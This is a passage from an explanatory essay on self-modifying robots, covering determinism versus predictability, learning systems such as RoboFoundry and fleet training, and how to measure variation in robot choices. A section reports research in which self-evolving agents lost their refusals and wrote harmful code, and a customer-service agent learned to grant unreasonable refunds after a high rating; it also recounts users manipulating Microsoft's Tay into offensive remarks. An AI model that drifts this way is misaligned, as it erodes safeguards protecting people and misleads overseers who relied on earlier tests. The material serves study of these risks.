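# Self-modifying robots: predicting and explaining their choices

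## How a robot chooses and what it can change about its choosing

A self-modifying robot changes the way it chooses its actions as it gathers experience. Most robots, once engineers have programmed or trained them, turn sensor readings into movements in the same way until somebody installs an update. A self-modifying robot keeps learning at work, so the way it chooses actions on Friday may differ from the way engineers tested on Monday. The methods come from robotics and machine learning, but whether anyone can predict or explain what such a robot does is as much a question for robot ethics.

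Alaieri and Vellino write in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that a robot may not be entirely predictable if it can modify both how it generates its options and how it calculates their consequences. Its behaviour "may become non-deterministic", and it may be hard for the robot or a person to explain how it reached a choice. Their early examples are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This matters, they think, because people will trust robots only after repeated good experience with decisions that people can predict and, in retrospect, explain. They imagine a robot that solves a complicated moral dilemma correctly while a person, who cannot compute as far ahead, concludes that it acted wrongly. Without an explanation, that person cannot find out who is right.

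The claim has three parts, and a robot could fail on any one of them while doing well on the others. Predictability depends on who is predicting and what they know. Determinism is a property of the machine, regardless of who is watching. Someone explains a choice afterwards, using whatever records survive, and the listener has to be able to follow the explanation. It therefore helps to look first at how a robot chooses.

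### From sensing to acting

Alaieri and Vellino divide a robot's progress from sensing to acting into five stages. The robot obtains information from sensors or over a data link, analyses it by sorting and combining the readings, generates alternative courses of action, selects one, and performs it. They treat generation and selection as the stages that matter for ethics, because a machine that can do only one thing makes no real choice.

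Their third stage, generating alternatives, combines two tasks. Their example is computing outcomes for a set of candidate decisions, which requires both coming up with the candidates and estimating the outcome of each. A robot can change how it does one without changing the other, so its *decision procedure* is best described as the steps by which it generates candidate actions, estimates their consequences and selects one.

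A robot from 2014 provides a simple example of generation and estimation. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, wanted a robot to carry a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Christian Blum, a visiting doctoral student, built such a simulation for the e-puck, a small laboratory robot. Winfield named it a consequence engine and described it in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014).

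*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) describes the design. A tracking component reports where nearby objects are and how they are moving, and the simulator arranges its virtual scene to match. A copy of the robot's own controller then drives the virtual robot through one candidate action for a fixed period of simulated time. The simulator records how far the robot got and whether it hit anything, then resets the scene and runs the next candidate. After all the candidates have run, the consequence evaluator passes the safe ones to the real controller, which picks the one that best serves the task.

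Winfield works through a case with a wall on the robot's left and a hole straight ahead. Moving ahead and to the left ends in a collision after 5 cm, and moving straight ahead puts the robot in the hole after 10 cm. Moving ahead and to the right covers 20 cm safely, and standing still is also safe. The evaluator passes the two safe actions to the controller, which goes right because standing still brings the robot no nearer its destination. The e-puck ran this loop twice a second, with about 30 candidate actions each time and a view roughly 70 cm ahead. The simulator ran on a laptop connected to the robot over WiFi, and it only blocked actions that it rated as bad.

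Another example in the same chapter shows how changing one number could change the robot's choice. Winfield adds a human walking towards the hole and rates outcomes from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot moves right, it bumps into her, which rates a 4. Under every other action she falls in, which rates a 10. His rule is that when the human's danger differs between actions, the robot must take the action least dangerous to her, so it bumps into her. Now suppose that something raised the rating for a bump to 10 but left the candidate actions and the simulation unchanged. Every action would look equally bad for the human, the rule would no longer apply, and the robot would look after its own safety while she fell in.

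The e-puck's engine doesn't change a rating like that by itself, but Winfield mentions earlier robots that altered their own machinery. A four-legged robot built by Josh Bongard and colleagues learned a new model of its body after it was damaged. Paul O'Dowd and colleagues put a simulator inside small wheeled robots, evolved new controllers in it, and replaced the live controller with a new one about once a minute. What an observer learned by studying one of those controllers would have applied for only about a minute.

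### Deterministic is not the same as predictable

Take an invented hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward and can go by corridor A or corridor B. It estimates 60 seconds for A and 80 seconds for B, and it selects the lower estimate, so it takes A. (These figures are illustrative, as are all the later ones for this robot.) Suppose also that after each trip it moves its estimate for that corridor halfway towards the time that the trip really took:

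new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (time taken − old estimate)

One morning the robot gets stuck behind a bed in corridor A and takes 110 seconds to get through. Its estimate for A rises from 60 to 85 seconds, so it takes corridor B on the next trip. The destination and the sensor readings at the pharmacy door are the same as before, and nobody has reprogrammed the robot.

That change is a *self-modification*, which is a lasting change that the robot makes to its decision procedure based on its own experience. A *version* is the complete state of the decision procedure between two self-modifications. The robot had one version before the bed and another after it.

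A robot is *deterministic* if the same version, in the same internal state and with the same inputs, always makes the same choice. The delivery robot is deterministic throughout. With estimates of 60 and 80 it always takes A, and with 85 and 80 it always takes B. A robot is *predictable* if a given observer can tell the choice in advance with the knowledge and time available. An engineer who can look up the two estimates will predict the delivery robot perfectly. A nurse who knows only that it has used corridor A all month will still expect A when the estimates change to 85 and 80, and will be wrong. A robot can also be largely predictable without being deterministic. If the robot took the corridor with the higher estimate on one random trip in a hundred, to keep its information up to date, it would no longer be deterministic, but the engineer would still be right 99 times in a hundred.

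This makes the middle part of Alaieri and Vellino's claim the weakest as stated. Changing a decision procedure does not by itself introduce chance. If the updating rule is fixed and has no random step, the first version and everything that has happened to the robot determine every later version. Self-modification does mean that the present inputs alone no longer determine the choice, so the robot's choices look random to somebody who logs the inputs and ignores the versions. Perhaps they meant only this. Their "may" also allows for robots that try actions at random in order to learn, as many do in *reinforcement learning*, where a robot learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In those robots the chance comes from the random trials, which an engineer could in principle record.

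The delivery robot is better described as *history-dependent*, because its present choice depends on its past experiences and their order. Suppose staff send it through corridor A on two test runs, a slow one that takes 110 seconds and a clear one that takes 60. If the slow run comes first, the robot's estimate for A rises from 60 to 85 and then falls to 72.5, and the robot prefers A. If the slow run comes second, the estimate stays at 60 and then rises to 85, and the robot prefers B. Someone with a summary of the week's trips that left out their order could not predict which corridor the robot would choose.

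### The parts that can change

Alaieri and Vellino borrow a distinction between top-down and bottom-up design. In the top-down approach, a programmer installs the decision rules, and the outcomes are predictable. In the bottom-up approach, the programmer builds an open-ended system that learns from its choices and mistakes, and so can "self-modify its decision-making system". They also allow for hybrids that learn within fixed principles. This distinction describes how the robot got its decision procedure, but not which part of that procedure changes.

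A more exact inventory comes from Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that improve after deployment. They describe a deployed robot by five components, s = (π, Φ, M, W, B). Here π is the *policy*, the rule or network that maps the robot's situation to an action. Φ is perception, and M is memory, in which they include stored skills and whatever the robot has learned about how the world behaves. W is the workflow by which the robot plans and divides up a task, and B is the body as the software knows it, down to the calibration of its sensors. An updating mechanism E takes the present state s, the new experience e and some settings θ, and produces the next state:

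s′ = E(s, e, θ)  and  θ′ = F(θ, e)

In the second equation, the settings of the updating mechanism can also change, through a slower process F. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a fast loop from a slow one. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while s stays fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, the robot commits changes to s. Each pass of the slow loop that alters the decision procedure starts a new version.

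Nguyen and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it meets three criteria. It must be driven by experience, meaning the robot's own attempts, data it generated, or human feedback. It must persist, so a detour around a wet floor does not count. And it must be autonomous, meaning the robot has some mechanism for starting its own exploration, reflection or reconfiguration. The third criterion is weak because they also recognise a "passive" kind of self-evolution that begins only when outsiders supply data and control. Of the 32 representative methods or groups of methods they classify, they mark 18 as passive.

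In *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) draw a stricter distinction between adaptive and self-evolving robots. An adaptive robot adjusts its behaviour within a given system, typically by changing a model's parameters, whereas a self-evolving robot changes the system that produces the behaviour, including how it organises memory, how it frames its tasks and even its physical body. By that standard, the delivery robot with its shifting estimate is only adaptive. The distinction may be useful to designers, but it doesn't matter much to someone who has to account for a late delivery, since one changed number was enough to send the robot down the other corridor.

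For the purpose of explaining choices, five kinds of change are worth keeping apart.

An **action value** is a number that stands for how well an action tends to turn out in a given situation. The robot looks it up or computes it, without having to simulate anything. In a simple robot, the values fill a short table. In most current ones, they are implicit in the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. One such network is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, criticize these models because the task's requirements, its progress and any recovery from failure are buried inside sequences of actions, where people can hardly inspect or revise them. They trained one model with the instruction hidden from it, and it still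 succeeded in 92.3% of trials. An otherwise identical model that could read the instruction succeeded in 96.2%, so its success alone doesn't show that it was following the instruction.

The **world model** predicts what will follow from an action. Winfield's simulator was built by hand, but many newer robots learn their world models. Nguyen and colleagues describe DayDreamer, a system in which a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand and walk on a real floor in about an hour. It used a learned world model to simulate many steps for each real one. It then took ten minutes to learn to withstand pushes.

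**Memory and skills.** A new skill, which may be a short program or a trained network, adds a candidate action. LOTUS, another system in the survey, builds a library of skills from human demonstrations. A person could list the skills in this library but could not read them, because each one is a neural network.

**Planning code.** In some robots, a language model now writes or edits the program the robot uses to plan, check and recover. Gao and colleagues favour programs because people can validate them, compare them with earlier versions and roll them back.

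A robot can change **the updating mechanism itself**, which determines how it will learn from now on. Only two entries in the survey's classification involve this kind of change. A more recent case is ENPIRE, a project by Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley. Its AI coding agents read research papers, form hypotheses and rewrite the training code of real robot arms, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*.

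Changes to a robot's perception or to its body's calibration alter the inputs to its decision procedure. A robot that starts to mistake a trolley for a wall will choose differently even though its preferences haven't changed.

| What changes | Stage of choice affected | Delivery robot (illustrative) | Can a person read the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | Estimation | The estimate for corridor A goes from 60 to 85 s | Yes in a short table; no in network weights |
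| World model | Estimation | The robot learns that beds fill corridor A at nine o'clock | Yes for a map or a setting; no for a learned network |
| Memory and skills | Mostly generation; estimation too, where stored notes inform it | The robot learns to use a service lift, which adds a third route | Yes for notes and programs; no for a skill held in a network |
| Planning code | Generation, estimation or selection | The robot stops choosing a whole route and decides again at each junction | Yes, given time and some programming |
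| Updating mechanism | None at first, any of them later | The robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way after each trip, no longer half | The new setting, yes; its effects, only by working them through |

The last row is easy to underrate. With a step of one tenth, the 110-second trip would have raised the estimate for A only from 60 to 65, and the robot would have stayed with corridor A. Someone who looked for the reason in the two estimates would find nothing odd.

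Robots can also change based on one another's experience. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pool records of their attempts, and a central system retrains a policy on them, with particular attention to failures, then sends the new policy to the whole fleet. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a similar loop that uses reinforcement learning to update one shared vision-language-action model. The phrase "from its own experience" fits these robots poorly, because a robot may receive new weights that make it turn left today because of something that happened to a different robot in another building.

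### An edit at a time: RoboFoundry

Self-modification is easiest to see in systems that change the text and code around a neural network but leave the network itself unchanged. In *RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a language model can search, read, add, modify and delete files that contain instructions, worked examples, rules about what to remember, and skills such as grasping or moving to a place. Liang and colleagues regard the model and its files together as the robot's policy, since the same model behaves very differently with different files.

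In each cycle, the robot attempts a task, and the system records what it observed, what it did and the outcome. After a failure, the model reads the record and attributes the failure to one of six capabilities: perceiving, reasoning, planning, saving something to memory, retrieving it, or using it. The model then proposes an edit to the files behind that capability, and the robot tries the task again with the edit. The system commits the edit if it fixes the failure and discards it otherwise.

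A committed edit at first applies only to its own task. To test whether it should apply more widely, the language model rewrites it as a general rule and retrieves stored records of other tasks where the same capability failed and a repair worked. It uses the rule to propose a new repair for each of these failures, then scores each proposal against the repair that worked. The rule joins the general system if the proposals score at least as well on average. This test is an *update gate*, a check that a modification must pass before the robot adopts it. Its weakness is that the same language model writes and scores the rule, and it compares the repairs without running the other tasks again.

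Liang and colleagues trace one run in detail, on simulated household tasks that test spatial relations, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. Of six candidate edits, the system first committed three, which raised success on the tasks used for evolution from 21.4% to 50.0%, and then discarded two. The last candidate raised success to 78.0%, and the system promoted it to general use. About half of the total gain came from that last edit. Someone who had followed the run and just seen two candidates fail would have had little reason to expect such a large gain.

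The 78.0% was measured on tasks the system had practised. On the full benchmark of 1,128 simulated tasks, average success for GPT-5.5 rose from 56.9% to 72.7%. The 72.7% includes attempts made while the system was still changing. With promotion to general rules switched off, average success reached 65.5%.

The system is useful for studying explanation because people can read its edits. In one household task, the robot had to move every bottle of cleanser from a sink to a sofa. The original instructions allowed plans of up to 20 actions, and the robot kept trying to pick up a bottle that was out of reach. Under the accepted revision, which doesn't mention cleanser or sofas, the robot should prefer one action at a time, look again after moving, and move closer after a failed grasp before trying again. When judging whether something is near, it should trust the environment's feedback over what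 the camera seems to show. With the new rules, the robot walked to the right table, picked up the bottle and finished the job.

The limit on plan length changes which candidates the robot generates, and the rule about feedback changes how it estimates whether a grasp will work. This describes the modifications about as well as any account could, but it doesn't fully explain the robot's choices. The language model selects an action by processing the sentence "prefer one action" and everything else in its context through weights that nobody has edited and nobody can interpret. A person can therefore know exactly what changed between two versions and still be unsure why the later one reached for one bottle rather than another.

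In *Zetta ζ*, Ding, Mi and colleagues (2026) leave the robot's movement policy unchanged and evolve small programs that monitor it and start a recovery when something goes wrong. Winfield's consequence engine similarly ran alongside the controller and blocked bad actions. The system adds a new program only after validating it. In simulation, the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 34.5% to 90.8%. Progress again came in jumps. On a task of putting a wine bottle in a bowl, the success rate stayed low for several rounds, then rose from 15% to 95% once the system had found the right check and recovery.

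### Learning first and acting later

A robot can modify itself during practice and then stay fixed while it works, as in *EmbodiedEvo* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the main tests, first practises each task in a single simulated scene, which it can reset as often as its budget allows. It writes Python programs to control the robot, observes the results, and saves files of skills and lessons. Skills are procedures that worked, such as a way to pinch a ring by its rim. Lessons record when a procedure applies, how it has failed, and what to check first. After practice, the files become read-only, and a fresh agent with no other memory of the practice attempts the task in each new scene.

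On matched scenes, the saved files raised the success rate from 8.50% to 30.17%. In the full evaluation of 2,100 attempts, where the agent also had a guide to the tasks, the success rate was 37.82%. The gains varied by task. In the five test scenes for stacking blocks, the agent never succeeded without the files and always succeeded with them, but it failed every attempt at inserting a key, with or without the files.

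Freezing keeps one version of the skills and lessons throughout testing, so differences between two attempts cannot come from something the robot learned in between. RoboFoundry, by contrast, can start a new version after any attempt. A frozen robot's actions can still vary because the agent writes and revises code during each attempt. That code controls the arm, though it is discarded when the attempt ends. Freezing also prevents the robot from learning from its mistakes on the job.

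A different model can also use the frozen files. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 3.17% of attempts without any files, 2.50% with files from its own practice, and 12.03% with files that Astra had written. A robot running Sol with Astra's files acts on lessons from experience it never had, as a robot in a fleet does, but these lessons are at least in plain text.

### How far this has left the laboratory

The gains in these last systems come almost entirely from simulation. Liang and colleagues tested RoboFoundry on a real two-armed robot that had to assemble a nesting doll. It succeeded in seven of ten trials, compared with three of ten for the movement policy alone, a difference that chance could easily produce. ENPIRE ran on eight real two-armed stations and reached up to 99% success on some delicate tasks, after people had helped to set up the safety limits and automatic scoring. The Decoder reports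 that all three coding agents compared in the ENPIRE research could push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed on the real table. Gao and colleagues also used a real two-armed robot, and claim only partial self-evolution.

The strongest evidence from physical robots comes from fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, and that across five real tasks the policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on robots that had contributed no training data. This kind of change is also the hardest for a person to interpret.

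Companies claim more than published results support. Reimagine Robotics, founded by former Google DeepMind staff, says its robots learn on the job from workers who show them a task and correct them on the spot. It says the robots already tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics business and help take apart used hard drives. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) bases its account on the company's press release, which gives no success rates. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has announced that it is developing software that would let its robots write their own code and simulations, with people still assessing the results, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026).

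Robots are still usually frozen after training. Nguyen and colleagues say this of humanoids in general, and Kris De Asis, a researcher at the Openmind Research Institute, said much the same of many robots today in Global Times' *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (2026). People train these robots with demonstrations or simulation, De Asis said, and what the robots have learned then stays largely fixed. The kindergarten is a controlled facility where robots may bump into walls and learn from it. De Asis said sturdier hardware was an immediate need, because robots that learn this way must be able to withstand their mistakes. According to Feng and colleagues, no existing system changes all of its parts together on its own. A hospital that bought a self-modifying delivery robot now would most likely get one with a fixed core network and a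 few parts that learn, and its staff would need to know which parts those were.

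## Measuring how much the robot's choices vary

Once the hospital's staff know which parts of their robot learn, they can measure how much its choices vary and find out whether the cause is chance or a change in the robot. An engineer can often remove random variation by tracing it to a piece of hardware or software, but a change in the robot may be what the hospital paid for.

### The same two trips in a different order

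In the delivery robot example, the illustrative estimates are 60 seconds for corridor A and 80 for corridor B, and the robot uses the halfway updating rule. Suppose one trip through A would take 110 seconds because of a bed, and another would take 30 because the corridor is empty.

The order of the trips, not chance, determines whether the robot switches. If the slow trip comes first, the estimate for A rises to 85 and the robot switches to B, so it never makes the fast trip. If the fast trip comes first, the estimate falls to 45, then rises to 77.5 after the slow trip. This is still below 80, so the robot stays with A.

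Order matters more here than it would if staff picked the trips, because the robot's choices determine what it learns. If staff had sent the robot through A again after the slow trip, the 30-second run would have lowered its estimate for A from 85 to 57.5 seconds, and it would have gone back to using A. Left alone, it will avoid A for as long as B keeps taking 80 seconds, so it cannot find out that A is clear.

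A very small difference can have the same effect. After one trip of *t* seconds through corridor A, the estimate is 30 + *t*/2, which exceeds 80 when *t* exceeds 100. If the trip takes 99 seconds, the estimate is 79.5 and the robot keeps using A, but if it takes 101 seconds, the estimate is 80.5 and the robot switches to B. Somebody who blocked a doorway for two seconds could therefore change the robot's route for weeks.

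Most small differences fade, however. If two robots start with different estimates for A and then make identical trips through it, the updating rule halves the difference each time, so less than a thousandth remains after ten trips. The difference lasts only if it leads the robots to choose differently, because they then have different experiences. To find where history matters, an engineer can therefore look for choices where the robot's estimates are nearly tied.

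### Where chance comes in

Robots behave non-deterministically, mostly for reasons that have little to do with self-modification. The exception is exploration, the random trials by which many robots learn. Exploration makes individual trips harder to predict, but it can also make a robot's choices depend less on its history. One random 30-second trip through A would be enough to make the delivery robot switch back from B to A.

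Random trials usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If an engineer saves the seed, the generator is part of the robot's internal state, and the robot is deterministic. Developers don't always save the seed. In *AgentGA* (2026), a system in which coding agents improve programs over several generations, neither the language model nor the search uses a fixed seed, so nobody can repeat a run exactly. Two chains of work from the same start may at first differ only in which file the agent reads, but later search in quite different directions.

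Language models add randomness of their own. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can instead make the model always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same text.

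A language model often gives different answers to the same question even under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable next token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this by running four models under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and number of requests handled together. Computers round numbers, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two are added first, and parallel hardware groups its sums in different ways. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A few changed answers can produce a spread that large on so few problems, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about 1 point. With a 32-bit format, the model's accuracy on the competition didn't vary.

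In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. This mechanism resembles the two-second delay in corridor A.

Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware deliberately, but output can vary on a single server too. The company Thinking Machines attributes this mainly to changing load, in a post summarised by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using it, and batch size affects the arithmetic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also names batch size as the most common source of numerical noise. A delivery robot that runs its model on board, one request at a time, should largely avoid the problem. If it queries a shared server instead, it could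 take a different corridor because other users' requests changed the batch size. Thinking Machines also published code that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch size, and used it to run one model deterministically.

The timing of messages inside the robot can also make its choices vary. Many robots run on ROS 2, software that lets separate programs for sensing, planning and movement exchange messages. According to *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026), ROS 2 ties the order of work to physical time, so the order depends on which message arrives first and how long each program took to start. If a new reading from corridor A and the signal to choose a route arrive almost together, a millisecond's delay could determine whether the robot uses the reading.

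*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) removes this source by making every program read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times. An engineer could check whether a robot has the problem by adapting a test from *RSLCPP* (2026). Each program keeps a number and, whenever it handles a message, scrambles that number using the message and the time. If two runs with the same inputs end with different numbers, the order or timing of the work differed.

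Sensor noise doesn't make a robot non-deterministic by the strict definition, because a noisy reading is a different input. But nobody can give a physical robot exactly the same input twice, so anyone who tries to repeat a situation will see some variation.

### A rescuer that dithered

A robot's choices can vary widely even if it doesn't learn. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested an e-puck robot with a consequence engine, which simulates each candidate action before the robot acts. Other e-pucks stood in for humans and drove towards a virtual hole that they could not sense. When one of them was in danger, the test robot headed it off in every run. The researchers then added a second endangered robot at the same distance from the hole.

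In 33 runs with two endangered robots, the rescuer saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, though it had time to save at least one. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield explains that the rescuer sometimes set off towards one robot, almost immediately detected the other, turned towards that one, and arrived too late for either. He and his colleagues had decided against programming a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it.

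Winfield and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one robot first. Because the engine ran only twice a second, detecting one danger slightly earlier could be enough to commit the rescuer to that robot. Learning cannot explain the variation, because the rescuer had a fixed set of actions and a "stateless controller", so it carried nothing over from one run to the next.

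The trials are good evidence that a robot's choices can vary widely without any self-modification. They also show that consistency depends on the situation, since the rescuer would have seemed perfectly reliable in tests with only one robot in danger. Some history-dependence might have helped, because a rescuer that remembered which robot it had set out to save would have had a reason not to turn round.

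### Separating chance from history

To measure chance alone, an engineer has to freeze one version of the robot and put it in the same situation many times, restoring its internal state before each run. Without the freeze, the robot would learn from each run and change during the test. Any variation that remains comes from chance inside the robot or from small differences in the set-up.

The engineer can then test other versions of the same robot in that situation, followed by identically built robots that have worked on different wards. If these robots' choices differ from one another much more often than each robot's own choices differ across repeated trials, the extra variation comes from their histories.

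A hypothetical example shows why it is important to keep the versions apart. Suppose the delivery robot takes the corridor with the higher estimate on a random 1% of trips. The version before the slow trip takes corridor A in 99% of runs, and the version after it takes B in 99%. Two runs of the same version disagree about 2% of the time (2 × 0.99 × 0.01), while a run from one version disagrees with a run from the other about 98% of the time. Someone who pooled equal numbers of runs from both versions would find each corridor chosen half the time, and might conclude that the robot was choosing at random.

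The building changes too, so the engineer also needs a comparison robot that does the same work with its learning switched off. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for software agents that trade in simulated markets. Each agent had five opportunities to learn. Before the first and after each one, the researchers tested a copy of the agent, with its notes and skills frozen, on episodes it had never learned from. They repeated each test to separate the language model's randomness from the effects of learning. For comparison, an agent that kept no notes went through the same sequence of tasks.

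An average can hide much larger losses in the worst cases. Lin and colleagues compared nine methods with the agent that kept no notes, and only one, SkillOpt, lost more of an earlier ability than that agent did. Its average loss was 0.5 points greater on the benchmark's scale, but the average over its worst tenth of cases was 5.2 points greater. Similarly, a hospital could see a reassuring average across its fleet of robots even if a few robots had become much worse. Measurements like these on physical robots are scarce, and Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep changing.

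### How many runs are enough

Suppose that a frozen version of the delivery robot takes corridor A in all of 20 test runs. It might still take B occasionally. If it does so with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no deviation in *N* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The largest *p* that the test leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

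*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

For 20 clean runs, the upper limit is about 14%. On a ward with 100 deliveries a day, a robot with 20 clean runs could therefore still produce about 14 surprises a day. To bring the limit down to 1%, the engineer needs about 300 clean runs, which take five hours at one minute each, not counting the time to reset the robot. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to policies trained by reinforcement learning and calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough for a limit of 5% at a lower confidence level of 90%.

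The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty runs on one quiet afternoon share the same light, battery and server load, and may miss what happens when the ward is busy.

When a robot deviates, its rate of deviation is also hard to estimate precisely. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robots in simulation, reports that when the true rate is near 50%, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials and about 10 points after a hundred. By a standard calculation, the 14 failures in Winfield's 33 runs are consistent with an underlying failure rate anywhere from roughly 27% to 59%.

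Comparing two versions takes even more runs. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of one policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). Even with that gap, there is still about an 11% chance that the second policy is better. Suppose an engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new version of the delivery robot leaves its usual corridor in 10% of runs, up from 5%. By the usual statistical standard, that takes about 435 runs of each version.

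Few robot experiments run close to that many tests. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real hardware, and warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Self-modification makes the problem worse, because the delivery robot has a new version to test after every trip and nobody will run 300 tests between deliveries. The engineer can test a sample of versions, or run many more tests in simulation, though the simulator may leave out some real sources of chance. For a robot this simple, reading the two estimates is easier than either.

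### What self-modification adds

The best measurements of self-modification come from software agents. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse websites and write notes for themselves after each task. They tested two note-writing methods and an agent that kept no notes on twelve groups of tasks, with three complete runs of each. Results varied more between runs with notes than without in 17 of the 24 pairings of method and task group. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without notes, 7.8 with one method and 2.8 with the other. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the count across all 24 pairings is stronger evidence than any single pairing.

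One of their examples shows how the spread can grow. An agent had to find the distance between two places, but the map website sometimes failed to load in time. When that happened, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest line between two points on a globe. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the formula in its notes and used it again. The earlier the agent saved the formula, the more often it relied on it later.

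The order of the tasks also mattered. In the usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, the better method raised average success by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, success fell to 4.5 points below that of the agent without notes. Giving the note-writing model more information about its tasks and surroundings recovered about a third of the loss.

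So Alaieri and Vellino's worry about non-determinism has some merit. Self-modification can make the effects of chance last, though it doesn't create chance. A slow web page would spoil one answer from a fixed agent, but it can affect hundreds of answers from an agent that learns from the episode.

The change can also be for the worse in ways nobody intended. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, called this "misevolution" and tested for it in language models and software agents, not robots. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model stayed the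 same and its sampling was nearly deterministic, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop in refusals.

They found a similar decline when an agent system optimised its workflow. After 20 rounds of tuning on harmless coding tasks, its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless: it made three attempts at each task and combined them into a final answer. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones.

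Safety declined at different speeds. When models trained themselves on data they had generated, it declined gradually over 200 steps. In a customer-service agent that learned from remembered conversations, safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shao and colleagues ran this agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings.

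Ten queries per check make each reading imprecise, and this was a single history. Another copy of the agent might never have met that customer. But if the collapse is real, passing a test at round 50 did not predict how the agent would behave at round 60. The agent had not become erratic, since anyone who had read the new entry in its memory could have guessed that it would be generous with refunds. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, argue for repeated measurement on the same grounds, that in such agents "past events become future causes".

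### How far Tay supports the claim

Alaieri and Vellino use Tay, the Twitter chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, as an early example of an adaptable machine that is hard to trust. Microsoft designed Tay to adapt its writing to the messages its followers sent. Users soon manipulated it into making racist and sexist remarks, which its programmers had not predicted.

The Tay episode supports the claim about predictability, at least for the programmers, who knew the program but not what thousands of strangers would send it. The people who manipulated Tay evidently predicted its responses rather well, since they got the remarks they wanted.

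The failure of the chatbot Tay is weak evidence of non-determinism. To show that Tay was non-deterministic, someone would need to have given the same version of it the same messages more than once and compared the replies, and Alaieri and Vellino cite no such test. They also don't separate lasting changes in Tay from its immediate reactions to hostile messages, although a chatbot that learned nothing could still have written something offensive when provoked. They blame part of the failure on the language technology of the time, which left Tay unable to detect that a remark would offend.

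## What can be guaranteed before the robot acts

Even after 300 clean test runs, the delivery robot might still do something else on one trip in a hundred. Some behaviour needs a stronger guarantee. If the robot must never enter the isolation ward, for example, the hospital would like a proof before the robot leaves the pharmacy that it never will, whatever it has learned. No checker can answer such questions correctly for every possible robot, but the hospital only needs an answer about its own robot.

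### Why no checker works for every robot

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given *non-trivial* property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does, regardless of how it is written.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will ever finish. Suppose an algorithm could always decide this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "it finishes" and finishing if the answer is "it loops". The algorithm would be wrong about that program, so no such algorithm exists.

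Suppose somebody had a detector for another property, such as printing the word "ward". To find out whether a program X finishes, a programmer could write a new program that runs X silently and then prints "ward". The new program prints the word only if X finishes, so the detector would solve the halting problem. A similar construction works for any non-trivial property.

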